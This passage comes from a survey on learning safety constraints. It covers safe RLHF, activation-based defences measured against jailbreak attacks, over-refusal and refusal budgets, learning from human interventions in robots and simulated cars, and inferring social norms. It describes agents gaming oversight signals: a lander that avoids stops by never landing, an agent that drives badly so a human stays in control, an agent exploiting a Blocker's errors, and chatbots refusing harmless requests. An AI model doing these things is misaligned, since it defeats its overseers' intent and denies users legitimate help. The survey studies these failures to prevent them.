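For example, the lock-forcing reply is preferred for helpfulness, but after the switch the locksmith reply is preferred. An optional margin $\Delta$ pushes the probabilities of safe and unsafe replies further apart. *BSO* (2026) calls this margin a heuristic because it doesn't follow from the objective, although Kim and colleagues prove that it leaves the best policy unchanged.

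On a dataset with about 27,000 training pairs, Kim and colleagues report nearly 100% safety, but acknowledge that this strictness makes the chatbot more conservative. The theoretical guarantee applies to the ideal policy, whereas a real network never assigns a reply a probability of exactly zero. One mistaken "unsafe" label can reverse a preference, and deleting pairs in which both replies are unsafe discards any information that one was much worse than the other.

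Direct training can also overfit. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links this to models learning unequally from the preferred and rejected replies, and adjusts how strongly the model trains on each.

### Limits on the model's internal state

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, leave the chatbot's weights alone and learn limits on its activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text. They took the idea from Lindner and colleagues' hull of safe feature totals. A small added network turns the activations into features $f$, and the text counts as safe if

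$$\phi_k^\top f\le\xi_k\quad\text{for every }k=1,\dots,K .$$

Each condition defines one face of a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat sides. Chen and colleagues learn the directions $\phi_k$ and thresholds $\xi_k$ from texts labeled safe or unsafe. Unlike Lindner's hull, this polytope is a trained classifier with no guarantee, so it can label unsafe texts safe and safe texts unsafe.

Before the model generates each new word fragment, the method checks whether the activations are inside the polytope. If they aren't, it looks for the smallest change that would bring them back inside before the model continues. Chen and colleagues tested this on three models with nine kinds of attack, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For each model, they had trained the polytope on examples of the three attacks that were most effective against it.

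| Model | Successful attacks, before | Successful attacks, after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% |

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, barely changed. But when Chen and colleagues used the same kind of polytope to reject requests outright, Ministral's score fell from 63.4% to 28.5%. The classifier must have rejected many harmless exam questions that the gentler correction let the model answer. Ministral also often produced incoherent text under attack, so some of the failed attacks may have produced nonsense rather than a coherent refusal.

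Some faces came to respond to particular kinds of harm, such as kidnapping or bullying, although the training examples were labeled only "safe" or "unsafe". Performance stopped improving beyond about 20 to 30 faces, and many faces were rarely active. In a follow-up, *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), the learned constraints converged to just two planes.

### Whose idea of harm?

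Whether the lock-forcing reply is harmful depends partly on the labeling rules. *CourtGuard* (2026) compared the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF with a stricter policy and found that some of them changed. Most of these labels were for borderline replies that presented facts neutrally but could still help someone do harm. The labels changed because the two sets of rules differed, not because of random labeling errors.

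Developers increasingly use language models as annotators. *MME-Safety* (2026) compared GPT-4o with 35 people and found that it matched their majority vote on 93.9% of severity labels. Across nine labels for replies, the average match was 92.4%. This is good evidence that a model can reproduce a majority view, but a majority vote leaves out the judgments of people who disagreed.

Those people may share a cultural background. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both the raters' demographics and where they came from. In six of the eight, a rater's cultural zone helped predict her ratings even after accounting for demographics such as age and gender. They estimate that for about 10% of items, a procedure that ignores culture would label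 the item safe even though people from some cultural background would find it unsafe. Language models could help find such items, but were unreliable at predicting how people from different cultures would rate them.

However, culture accounted for only about 5% of the variation between raters on average, so two people from the same country can still differ greatly.

People also disagree about refusals. The instructions for *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a Southeast Asian benchmark, require annotators to label every refusal as safe. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), which examined replies to Arabic prompts, annotators' ratings of a single reply sometimes ranged from 1 to 5. Such disagreement arose partly because some annotators saw a refusal as evasion.

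### Refusing harmless requests

If refusals always count as safe, a chatbot can minimize its cost by refusing everything. Only the helpfulness reward, or a separate limit on refusals, discourages this. Declining harmless requests, known as over-refusal, is like marking free grid cells as forbidden. For example, a constraint meant to stop car thieves can also make the chatbot refuse to help an owner who has locked herself out of her car.

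Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, measured both harmful replies and refusals of harmless requests in a small model that reads images and text. Simply instructing the model to decline harmful requests reduced harmful replies to adversarial prompts from 17.1% to 5.0%, but raised refusals of harmless requests that look risky from 3% to 25%. A low harm rate can therefore result from an excessive constraint, so it is hard to interpret without the refusal rate.

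### What a budget on a learned score means

Dai and colleagues required an average score of at most 0 in the first round and at most −3 in the next two. Even a limit of 0 is not a hard constraint, because scores can be negative and very safe replies can offset harmful ones. If harmless replies score −4 and harmful ones score 6, a limit of −3 allows 10% of replies to be harmful. If the harmless replies score −10 instead, the same limit allows 44%. Safe RLHF's measured harm rate was only 2.45%, but the limit of −3 could have allowed a much higher one. A score of −3 may also have meant different things in the last two rounds, because each had its own cost model.

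A budget is easier to interpret if the score is a probability. Han set two budgets of 0.10, one for harmful replies to harmful prompts and one for refusals of harmless prompts. These budgets limit the real rates only if the average score is correct. If the average score is too high by $b$, training with a budget of $\varepsilon$ pushes the real rate toward $\varepsilon-b$.

Han's scorer overstated refusals by 0.16, so meeting the budget would have required a refusal rate of −6%. The multiplier on the refusal constraint kept rising although the model was refusing only about 2% of harmless requests, and this pressure against refusing weakened the harm budget. With another scorer, Han cubed every harm and refusal probability used for the constraints, which preserves the ranking of replies but turns a score of 0.5 into 0.125. The harm constraint then became inactive and harmful replies rose from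 7.5% to 12.2%, which shows that a scorer can rank replies correctly and still fail to enforce a budget.

The training algorithm can also cancel the constraint's effect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares several replies to the same prompt and rescales their rewards to a standard spread. For a harmful prompt, Han's penalized reward is $1-(1+\lambda)p$, where $p$ is the harm score and $\lambda$ is the multiplier. The rescaling removes the factor $1+\lambda$, so the multiplier rises without changing the policy.

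To correct both problems, Han adjusted the scores to match labels on a few hundred training replies and used a version of GRPO that preserves the multiplier. Averaged over three runs, 4.8% of this model's replies to adversarial prompts were harmful, compared with 7.6% when the scores were uncorrected and 8.9% for standard GRPO without a budget. It also refused slightly more of the 100 harmless test requests: 4.0%, compared with 2.7% for uncorrected scores and 1.3% for standard GRPO.

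Even a corrected budget applies only to prompts like those in training. On HADES, a set of image-based attacks that Han had not used in training, 12.8% of the replies were harmful. This was above the 10% budget but far below the 28.9% for standard GRPO. The rates also depend on the judge, another language model that labeled the replies for both the correction and the main evaluation. When one person checked 200 replies, the estimated harm rate was 11.2% using her labels and 9.9% using the judge's.

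## What can be learned from human interventions and takeovers?

A person who supervises an agent while it acts can prevent harm, unlike someone who labels a recording afterwards. The moment when the supervisor steps in is further evidence of what behavior she will tolerate. For example, an instructor with her own pedals and steering wheel in a self-driving car can stop the car, nudge the wheel, or take over driving if she objects to what the car is doing.

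When a person supervising a self-driving car stops it, the stop suggests that something was wrong, but not which earlier action caused the trouble or what the car should have done instead. If she nudges the car to the left, the nudge shows the direction of the correction but not how far the car should move. If she takes over, the recording includes several seconds of driving that she finds acceptable, along with the action she overrode.

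Even so, the learner can't infer her exact limit from an intervention. If the car is traveling at 20 m/s, needs 40 meters to stop, and she brakes 60 meters from a wall, she may believe that 60 meters is the limit, or she may have left a one-second margin. A lack of intervention is ambiguous too, even if she is watching closely, because the car may have made its mistake in the last second before she stopped it, when she had not yet intervened.

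### A person who watches every frame

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) removed much of this ambiguity by slowing the task down. An agent learned to play Atari games while a person watched every frame and saw each action the agent proposed. If the action would cause a catastrophe, the person blocked it and substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. Every proposed action therefore got a label, because any action the person didn't block counted as allowed.

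After 4.5 hours, the person was replaced by the Blocker, a classifier trained on these labels. The game then ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours, with the Blocker checking every action. Missing a catastrophe is worse than blocking a harmless action, so Saunders and colleagues set the Blocker to block whenever its score exceeded a low threshold. If the threshold is too low, the agent can't learn the game, and the designer has to raise it.

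| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Dying on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, blocking cut the death rate by a factor of 50 but did not eliminate deaths. Catastrophes in that game were more varied, and the agent found situations that the Blocker misclassified. An agent that keeps exploring will tend to find such errors, because the Blocker stops only the dangerous actions it recognizes.

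Other agents, trained for comparison, received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but nobody blocked them. They never fully stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because the agent forgot the penalty after it learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and had to enter the zone again to relearn it. This is a reason to keep the learned constraint as a filter after training. The Pong Blocker also worked without changes on other agents, including one that had earlier been rewarded for entering the zone.

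A person could avert all of these catastrophes at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier, when nobody sees a reason to step in. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their implementation would need years of human labor for some other Atari games.

### The lander that never lands

An agent can also learn from interventions without a classifier. RLIF (Luo et al., 2024) gives the agent a negative reward when a person steps in, and it doesn't assume that the person's own actions are good. However, an agent could avoid interventions without doing the task.

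Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, work out how far apart the two can be. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the probability that the supervisor stops the agent when it takes action $a$ in state $s$. If $\rho$ is a policy's occupancy measure (the share of time it spends in each state-action pair), its average intervention rate is

$$\mathcal{I}(\rho)=\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

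In a finite environment, the occupancy measures $\rho$ of all policies form a polytope. The intervention rate is linear in $\rho$, so it is lowest on a face of this polytope, which may be a single corner, an edge or a larger flat side. Every policy whose occupancy measure lies on that face has the same lowest intervention rate.

If the best policy always takes the same action in a given state, and the supervisor stops every deviation from it, the face is a single point and the agent has to learn that policy. If she stops only one disastrous action, the face contains many policies, most of which may be useless. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on the face. A smaller difference means the agent can learn more about the task from the interventions.

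If it is possible to avoid all interventions, a learner that does so must also avoid some actions that the supervisor would never stop, because they lead to states where a stop is unavoidable. For example, a car may already be too close to a wall to brake in time, so the learner must avoid the earlier actions that brought it there.

Pronovost and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated lunar lander that a supervisor stops if it descends too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid these stops by staying away from the ground, so the lander never landed.

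### Staying close to a policy that knows the task

Their remedy, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts from a prior policy $\pi_0$ that already knows something about the task, usually from imitating demonstrations. RIFT maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|s_t)\big]\Big)\Big],$$

where the second term penalizes departures from the prior policy and $\omega$ is a small weight. Suppose the lander makes a single choice, and the prior policy lands safely 60% of the time, hovers 10% and crashes 30%. The supervisor stops only crashes. With a very small $\omega$, RIFT removes the crashes and keeps the other two options in their original proportions, so it lands 86% of the time. An agent that only avoids stops, with an entropy bonus to break ties, lands 50% of the time.

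If the prior policy had hovered 60% of the time and landed 10%, RIFT would land only 14% of the time. Pronovost and colleagues prove that no rule for choosing among the intervention-free policies works for every task. They also built a prior policy that had learned only to avoid stops. It succeeded in almost half its flights, and RIFT hardly improved on that.

They can guarantee that exact optimization never leaves the agent with more interventions than the prior policy had. An entropy bonus alone does not guarantee this, because a large one can increase the intervention rate.

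In a lander test where the supervisor stopped any action that was clearly worse than the best one, RIFT landed successfully in 99% of flights and RLIF in 62%. The gap narrowed when the supervisor tolerated fewer mistakes, as the theory predicts. When the supervisor reacted only to sideways movement, RIFT's failures were crashes into the ground, which the supervisor had never tried to prevent.

The implementation also has to distinguish a stop from the end of the task. If the learner is trained as though no reward can follow a stop, it will avoid stops above all else. Pronovost and colleagues saw the success rate collapse for this reason even when a stop carried no penalty. RIFT therefore counts the estimated value of the state after the stop.

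### Learning from the action she overrode

A human takeover stops the agent and also gives the learner a demonstration. HG-DAgger trains the agent to imitate what the person does while in control, but does not use the timing of the takeover. The agent may therefore learn how to recover from a mistake without learning to avoid it.

*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2023) explains why rewarding the agent with +1 for each human action and −1 for each action the human overrode fails. Standard reinforcement learning needs to know the state that follows an action, and nobody saw where the overridden action would have led. That leaves only the +1, which the agent can collect by driving badly so that the person stays in control.

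Proxy value propagation sets the values of the actions directly. If $Q(s,a)$ is the learned value, $a_h$ the human's action and $a_n$ the one she overrode, training minimizes

$$\big(Q(s,a_h)-1\big)^2+\big(Q(s,a_n)+1\big)^2$$

over the takeover steps. On all recorded steps, it also pulls $Q(s,a)$ toward $\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, the discounted value of the best action in the next state. High values thereby spread back to the steps that led to a good position. With a discount factor of 0.99, a value of 1 becomes 0.90 ten steps earlier.

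Peng and colleagues interpret a lack of intervention as approval, but they don't label those steps +1. They use them only to spread values from labeled steps. Leaving out the unlabeled steps reduced success in one driving simulator from 73% to 33%.

The formula can give a mistake a high value if the person takes over late. Suppose the car accelerates toward a junction, and she takes over one step later and brakes. Braking gets a value of 1, so the acceleration before it gets about 0.99. Only the action she overrode gets −1. The method therefore works best if she overrides the mistake itself rather than a later action.

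Peng and colleagues tested the method with real people controlling simulated cars. The table shows results for one simulator, where the reinforcement learning methods received the true reward and the constrained method also received the true cost.

| Method | Training steps | Steps under human control | Crashes in training | Crashes per test trip | Test trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
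| Proxy value propagation | 40,000 | 14,600 | 77 | 0.90 | 86% |
| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 39,000 | 56 | 1.98 | 5% |
| Standard reinforcement learning (TD3) | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,740 | 0.47 | 70% |
| Constrained reinforcement learning (SAC with a Lagrange multiplier) | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,840 | 0.72 | 73% |
| Human driving alone | 30,000 | 30,000 | 39 | 0.39 | 97% |

Training with a person caused far fewer crashes in total, but mainly because it was much shorter. Proxy value propagation had 1.9 crashes per 1,000 steps, compared with 1.7 for TD3 and 1.3 when a human drove alone. In test trips, the car trained with proxy value propagation reached its destination more often than the TD3 car but crashed about twice as often, so it seems to have learned less about what to avoid than about how to reach its destination.

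Training took a modest amount of human time. A version with a gamepad took about an hour for 37,000 steps, and training in two other driving environments took 30 and 16 minutes. But the person had to pay attention throughout, even when the agent was in control.

### One takeover and several predicted states

If a car heads for a parked truck and the instructor steers left, steering left would probably also have been correct a few tenths of a second later. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses this to learn more from each takeover. The system predicts the car's path over the next ten steps, or one second, if it keeps repeating its current action, and shows the path on the screen. If the path looks dangerous, the person takes control for those ten steps.

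The learner then records a preference for her action $a_h$ over the agent's action $a_n$, both in the current state and in the first $L$ predicted states. For each state $s$ on this list, it minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(a_h|s)-\beta\log\pi(a_n|s)\big),$$

which raises the probability of her action relative to the agent's. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. A second term imitates the steps she actually drove. The car learns about dangerous states it never entered.

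But her action was a response to the current state. Half a second closer to the truck, a gentle turn might not have been enough, and she would have braked. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how far the agent's performance can fall short of hers. The bound includes a term for how different the states in the preference data are from those the agent visits, which shrinks as $L$ grows, and a term for how often the copied preferences are wrong, which grows with $L$. In the driving tests, performance was best at $L=4$ and declined with longer horizons.

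With real human supervisors, the method reached a 76% success rate after 10,000 steps (12 minutes), and the person controlled the car for 2,900 of those steps. Proxy value propagation reached 46% in the same number of steps, with the person in control for 4,900. With a simulated supervisor, removing the preferences and keeping only the imitation cut success from 81% to 42%, so the preferences account for much of the gain.

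Even a crude prediction model, in which all other traffic stood still, worked almost as well as the full simulator, with 78% success. These experiments were all in simulation, though, and they assume that the person knows the right action and carries it out accurately.

### Corrections that give only a direction

Neither of these driving methods produces an explicit constraint. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, learn one from small corrections. Their robot uses model predictive control (MPC), which means that it plans several steps ahead, carries out the first one and plans again. The plan has to satisfy

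$$g_\theta(\xi)=\phi_0(\xi)+\theta_1\phi_1(\xi)+\dots+\theta_r\phi_r(\xi)\le 0,$$

where $\xi$ is the planned motion, the $\phi_i$ are features that the designer chose, and the weights $\theta$ are unknown. When the user pushes the robot left, the learner uses only the direction of the push and ignores its strength. It assumes that the push points toward safer behavior, discards the weights that would contradict it, and replans with weights from the remaining set.

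An example with one unknown number shows why a few corrections can be enough. Suppose a robot carries a tray along a corridor 160 cm wide and has to learn where the safe lane is. The user accepts any lane whose center lies within a certain 10 cm range. The robot first tries the middle of the corridor. If she pushes it left, it discards the right half and tries the middle of what remains. Each correction halves the remaining width without excluding any of her range. Four corrections would narrow 160 cm to 10 cm, so she needs at most four.

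If she still had to correct the robot a fifth time, the assumptions would have to be wrong. Perhaps no fixed lane is safe because people keep stepping into the corridor. Xie and colleagues prove more generally that, within a known number of corrections, their method either learns an acceptable constraint or establishes that the chosen features can't express one. When the features can't express one, most of the methods in earlier sections would return their best guess with no warning.

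The drawback of this efficiency is that mistakes can be permanent. If the user accidentally bumps the robot to the right in the first round, the one-number version discards the half of the corridor that contains her safe lane, and no later correction restores it. The proof still allows her judgment to vary from moment to moment, as long as it stays within her acceptable range.

If the robot leaves the safe region before the user can correct it, the user presses an emergency stop. Xie and colleagues treat everything before the stop as safe, which is true only if the user presses it in time. They tested the method with users in two simulation games and on a real robot arm that poured water while moving. They report that tens of corrections were enough.

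### Late, inconsistent and overcautious supervisors

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, measured how consistently people time their interventions. They collected 100 videos of robots failing at 52 manipulation tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would step in. Over half of the interventions differed in timing by more than a third of a second. For the less consistent operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

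A simulated version of the lander test shows how much late stops and other supervisor errors can matter. Pronovost and colleagues delayed the stops by a fixed number of steps, or made the supervisor miss some mistakes or raise false alarms. The table gives the share of successful landings.

| Supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and accurate | 62% | 99% |
| Stops 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
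| Stops 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses a mistake 90% of the time at each step | 45% | 99% |
| Raises a false alarm on about 90% of flights | 67% | 91% |
| Raises a false alarm on about 99% of flights | 59% | 61% |

RLIF's results varied a lot between runs, but long delays clearly ruined its performance, because it then penalized actions unrelated to the mistake. Delays and missed mistakes did little harm to RIFT. False alarms did more, because each one ends the flight before the rest of it can be observed. No people took part in these experiments. Training took 2.5 million steps, which a person would need almost 70 hours to watch at the pace of the gamepad trials.

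GAINS deals with inconsistent timing by learning a distribution of returns for each action instead of a single average. While exploring, it ranks actions by the average of their worst outcomes. The robot earns 10 points for success and loses 1 point if someone steps in, so unlike the lander it has an incentive to finish the task. Suppose one action returns 10 half the time and −1 the other half, while another always returns 4. The first has the higher average, 4.5, but if GAINS counts only the worst 70% of outcomes, the first scores 2.1 and the second scores 4, so the robot chooses the second.

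On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, GAINS reached over 90% success in 35 to 60 minutes. In a simulated task with boxes, it reached 94%, which Zhang and colleagues report as a 44% improvement over RLIF. Removing the cautious choice of actions lowered success by 13.4% and added 28 safety violations on average.

These results are promising for learning from real people, but they don't isolate the effect of inconsistent timing, because no comparison used the same supervisors with consistent timing. In the simulations, people decided when to intervene, but a trained policy supplied the corrective actions. On the two tasks where GAINS had a clear lead, that policy had been trained with GAINS, which may have given GAINS an advantage.

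A supervisor can also be consistently overcautious, in which case her errors don't average out. If she always stops the lander at a speed that is actually safe, the learner will treat that speed as forbidden. Pronovost and colleagues tested this by having the supervisor stop some descents that an expert pilot would make. RIFT learned to descend more slowly than the expert and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. These landings took longer, but a stricter supervisor could have left no permitted way to land.

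Constant supervision is tiring, and *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a way to reduce it. A second learned agent decides when to intervene, what to do and when to return control, while a human can still take over if needed. This makes a lack of human intervention harder to interpret, because the human may be relying on the second agent to make a decision she would otherwise have made herself.

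## Can social and ethical norms be inferred from behavior?

A norm is a rule that members of a group expect one another to follow, whereas the supervisors in the previous section enforced their own limits. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a care home, where new staff have to find out where to walk without disturbing residents, when they may change the television channel and how residents line up for snacks. These rules are unwritten, and a care robot would have to learn them too.

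Suppose a robot watches people use a fire door 30 times, and 24 times they leave it propped open. The staff disapprove of propping it open, but their hands are usually full. The robot also sees that everyone hangs their coat on the left-hand hooks, although nobody would object to a coat on the right. If it treats common behavior as permitted and rare behavior as forbidden, it will prop the door open and refuse to use the right-hand hooks.

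Observation shows how often people do something, but a norm depends on how they would react if someone did it. Inferring a constraint requires information about those reactions, because convenience and habit also affect what people do. Earlier methods looked for cases where people gave up reward. If people leave the right-hand hooks unused, for example, these methods don't infer a rule against using them, because those hooks offer no advantage. But people also give up reward out of taste or fear, when nobody expects them to.

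*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) raises a similar problem for groups of language-model agents. Different social processes can produce the same behavior, yet some researchers treat matching behavior in repeated games as evidence of a norm.

### Pac-Man and the ghosts

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, used examples to try to teach a norm against eating ghosts in the video game Pac-Man. The study appeared in 2019 as *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*. In the game, the player earns 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 500 if a ghost catches it. After swallowing a capsule, it can briefly eat ghosts for 200 points each.

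The demonstrations were 100 games by a policy trained with a penalty of 1,000 points per ghost eaten. 3% of its moves were random, to imitate human error. IRL then estimated weights for four events: eating a dot, winning, eating a ghost and losing. In the learned reward, the penalty for eating a ghost equaled the reward for eating 342 dots. The original penalty equaled the reward for at most 100 dots, so IRL correctly inferred that eating ghosts was penalized but overestimated the penalty.

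A policy trained on this reward ate 0.03 ghosts per game and scored 1,269 points on average, out of a possible 1,370 without eating ghosts. A policy trained only for points averaged 1,676. A third component, the orchestrator, chose which policy to follow at each step based on the distance to the nearest edible ghost. Its training objective weighted the learned reward by $\lambda$ and the game's points by $1-\lambda$.

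For moderate values of $\lambda$, the orchestrator used the constrained policy whenever a ghost was edible and the point-seeking policy otherwise, so an observer can see which policy is in control at any moment. The agent ate many ghosts when $\lambda$ was 0.215 or less and almost none when it was above 0.22. The designer chose $\lambda$, so the demonstrations alone did not determine whether the agent followed the norm.

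*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) is cautious about calling the constrained policy "ethical". The demonstrations would have looked the same if ghosts had been poisonous, so the agent learned that the demonstrator avoided eating ghosts, but not that anyone disapproved of eating them.

### Rules with "never" and "until"

Some norms depend on the order of events. If a robot's state records only its position, no cost on that state can express "don't enter a room until you have knocked". Linear temporal logic can express this rule because it has operators for "always", "eventually", "next" and "until".

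Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, search for a formula that the demonstrations satisfy much better than random behavior does. They measure how badly a trajectory $\tau$ breaks a formula $\phi$ by the smallest discounted number of time steps that one would have to delete to make the rest obey it:

$$\mathrm{Viol}_\phi(\tau)=\min_{N:\;\tau\setminus N\,\models\,\phi}\;\sum_{t\in N}\gamma^t ,$$

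where $N$ is the set of deleted steps and $\models$ means "satisfies". Suppose the rule is that a corridor must always be clear. If people block it for one step in ten and random behavior would block it for five, the rule scores $1-5=-4$, ignoring discounting. Lower scores are better. A rule that nothing can break scores zero, so the search has no reason to choose it. One lapse doesn't eliminate a rule, as it would in Scobee and Sastry's method.

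The search also selects for formulas with fewer symbols. It evolves 100 candidates over 50 generations by recombining and mutating them. Kasenberg and Scheutz ran it 20 times in each of two toy domains, neither of which involved social behavior.

In one domain, an agent could try to reach a good state, but each attempt had a 1% chance of success. The demonstrator tried at every step and succeeded once in 30 attempts. When the search used only the states, it found the true rule, "always good", in 2 of 20 runs and returned a rule that nothing can satisfy in the other 18. When it also used the actions, it found the true rule in all 20 runs. This matters for norms because people often try to follow them and fail.

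In the other domain, a robot had to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. The search never recovered this rule, and in all 20 runs it instead found the simpler rules "the room is always clean" and "the room is always eventually clean". Kasenberg and Scheutz say the first arguably describes the behavior better, because it is shorter and leads to the same trajectories. But the difference would matter if someone else could clean the room, since the original rule requires the robot to vacuum and the simpler ones require only a clean room.

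A person can read and correct such formulas more easily than a reward function, but inferring them takes a lot of computation. With actions included, the vacuum problem took about nine hours, although it had only 77 states. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that IRL could probably have handled both examples faster.

### Inferring a community's rules

The previous two methods would work the same way with a single demonstrator. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) uses the fact that norms are shared. Each agent assumes the others pursue their own interests while mostly following the same set of rules, so it can pool evidence from all of them.

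For each candidate rule $\nu$, the agent updates its probability after seeing another agent take action $a$ in state $s$:

$$P(\nu\mid a,s)\;\propto\;P(a\mid s,\nu)\,P(\nu),\qquad P(a\mid s,\nu)\;\propto\;e^{Q^\nu(s,a)},$$

where $Q^\nu$ is the value of the action to someone who follows the rule. Suppose a newcomer gives a 5% probability to a rule against taking apples from other people's land. Villagers who follow the rule walk past such apples 90% of the time, and villagers without it do so 30% of the time. Each villager who walks past triples the odds, so after five the probability is 93%. If a sixth takes an apple, it falls to 65%, but the rule remains a candidate.

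In the experiments, agents collected apples near a river that someone had to keep clean. A newcomer watched three experienced agents follow five norms for 300 steps and considered 68 candidate rules. Some were prohibitions and others obligations, such as cleaning the river within 20 steps once it was more than 30% polluted. By the end, the newcomer had accepted 83% of the true norms with at least 95% confidence. Yet only 32% of the rules it accepted were true norms, down from 47% a quarter of the way through.

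One false rule forbade moving when the river was more than 55% polluted. The experienced agents had never broken this rule, but only because regular cleaning kept pollution below that level. The learner also accepted overlapping versions of the same rule. It updated each rule separately, so a version that already explained the behavior did not reduce the evidence for the others.

The newcomer also missed a real duty. Farmers had to pay cleaners in apples, which meant chasing the cleaners, and they often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer gave this norm an average probability of only 0.4, because its model treated failed attempts as evidence that no norm existed.

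In a further test, new agents regularly replaced old ones. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps. Obligations applied only to certain roles, so newcomers had fewer agents to learn from. Agents also reconsidered every ten steps which norms to follow, and sometimes abandoned an obligation partway through.

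Three learners that started without any norms converged on shared rules, many of which served no purpose. Each agent's tentative compliance gave the others evidence that a rule existed. A robot that learns norms by watching other learning robots could therefore find strong behavioral evidence for a rule that no person wanted.

### The vase nobody broke

A robot may not need to watch people to learn what they care about. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) infer this from the state in which the robot finds a room. If a vase is still intact after people have been walking near it for weeks, they have probably been avoiding it.

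The robot sees only the current state $s_0$, so it considers every past that could have led there:

$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past}\mid\theta),$$

where $\theta$ contains the weights of the person's reward and the maximum causal entropy model gives the probability of each past. Suppose Alice has crossed the room five times, and each time one of two equally short routes would have broken the vase. If she doesn't care about it, it survives all five crossings with probability $0.5^5=0.03$. If breaking it costs her 3 points, she takes the safe route 95% of the time, and it survives with probability 0.78. An intact vase is therefore 25 times as likely if she cares. If both possibilities had equal probability beforehand, the probability that she cares is now 96%. After a single crossing, it would be only 66%.

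If the vase stood in a corner far from both routes, it would survive whether or not she cared about it, so the robot would learn nothing about her preference from finding it intact. Shah and colleagues tested this case and four others, comparing their method with a penalty for changing anything and a penalty for making states unreachable.

| Situation | Penalty for any change | Penalty for unreachable states | Inference from the state |
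|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on a possible route | Avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | Breaks it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Apples that Alice has been collecting | Collects none | Collects none | Collects them |
| Train that needs a battery, not mentioned in the task | Lets it stop | Lets it stop | Replaces the battery |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Avoids it | Avoids it | Breaks it |

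With the first penalty, the robot broke the train to keep it from moving. Inference from the state worked better because the robot could distinguish changes Alice wanted from those she didn't. The robot broke the distant vase only when it knew where Alice had started. When it didn't know, it considered routes on which the vase was in the way, and so avoided breaking the vase.

A longer history strengthens the evidence for prohibitions but can weaken it for goals. If a vase survives for 100 steps, someone probably protected it, but if Alice collected only two apples in that time, she probably didn't want many. The method also needs to know how the environment works and which features might matter. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) describes a house of cards as a more direct clue, because it can't form on its own, so someone must have cared enough to build it.

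These inferences are about what people wanted, which isn't enough to establish a norm. Alice, for example, may have spared the vase because she didn't want to cut her feet. The method can also miss conditions that people value but didn't create, such as oxygen in the air.

### Wrongdoing, rare duties and reactions

Common wrongdoing looks permitted when norms are inferred from behavior. People propped the fire door open on 24 of 30 occasions. If random behavior would leave it open half the time, the rule "always close the door" scores $24-15=+9$ on Kasenberg and Scheutz's measure, which is worse than having no rule. The six times people closed the door could still be strong evidence of a rule if leaving it open was tempting, like the nine trips on which the driver in an earlier section avoided the faster lane. But people may have closed it those six times only because they had a hand free.

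A robot can't infer a duty from behavior if it never observes a situation where the duty applies. If the fire alarm never sounds while the robot is watching, staff who have a duty to evacuate residents behave the same as staff who don't. More observation helps only if the alarm sounds, so the robot needs written rules, explanations or knowledge from other sources. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a language model could supply the initial probabilities of candidate norms or translate legal documents into formal rules. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) supports this idea for familiar norms.

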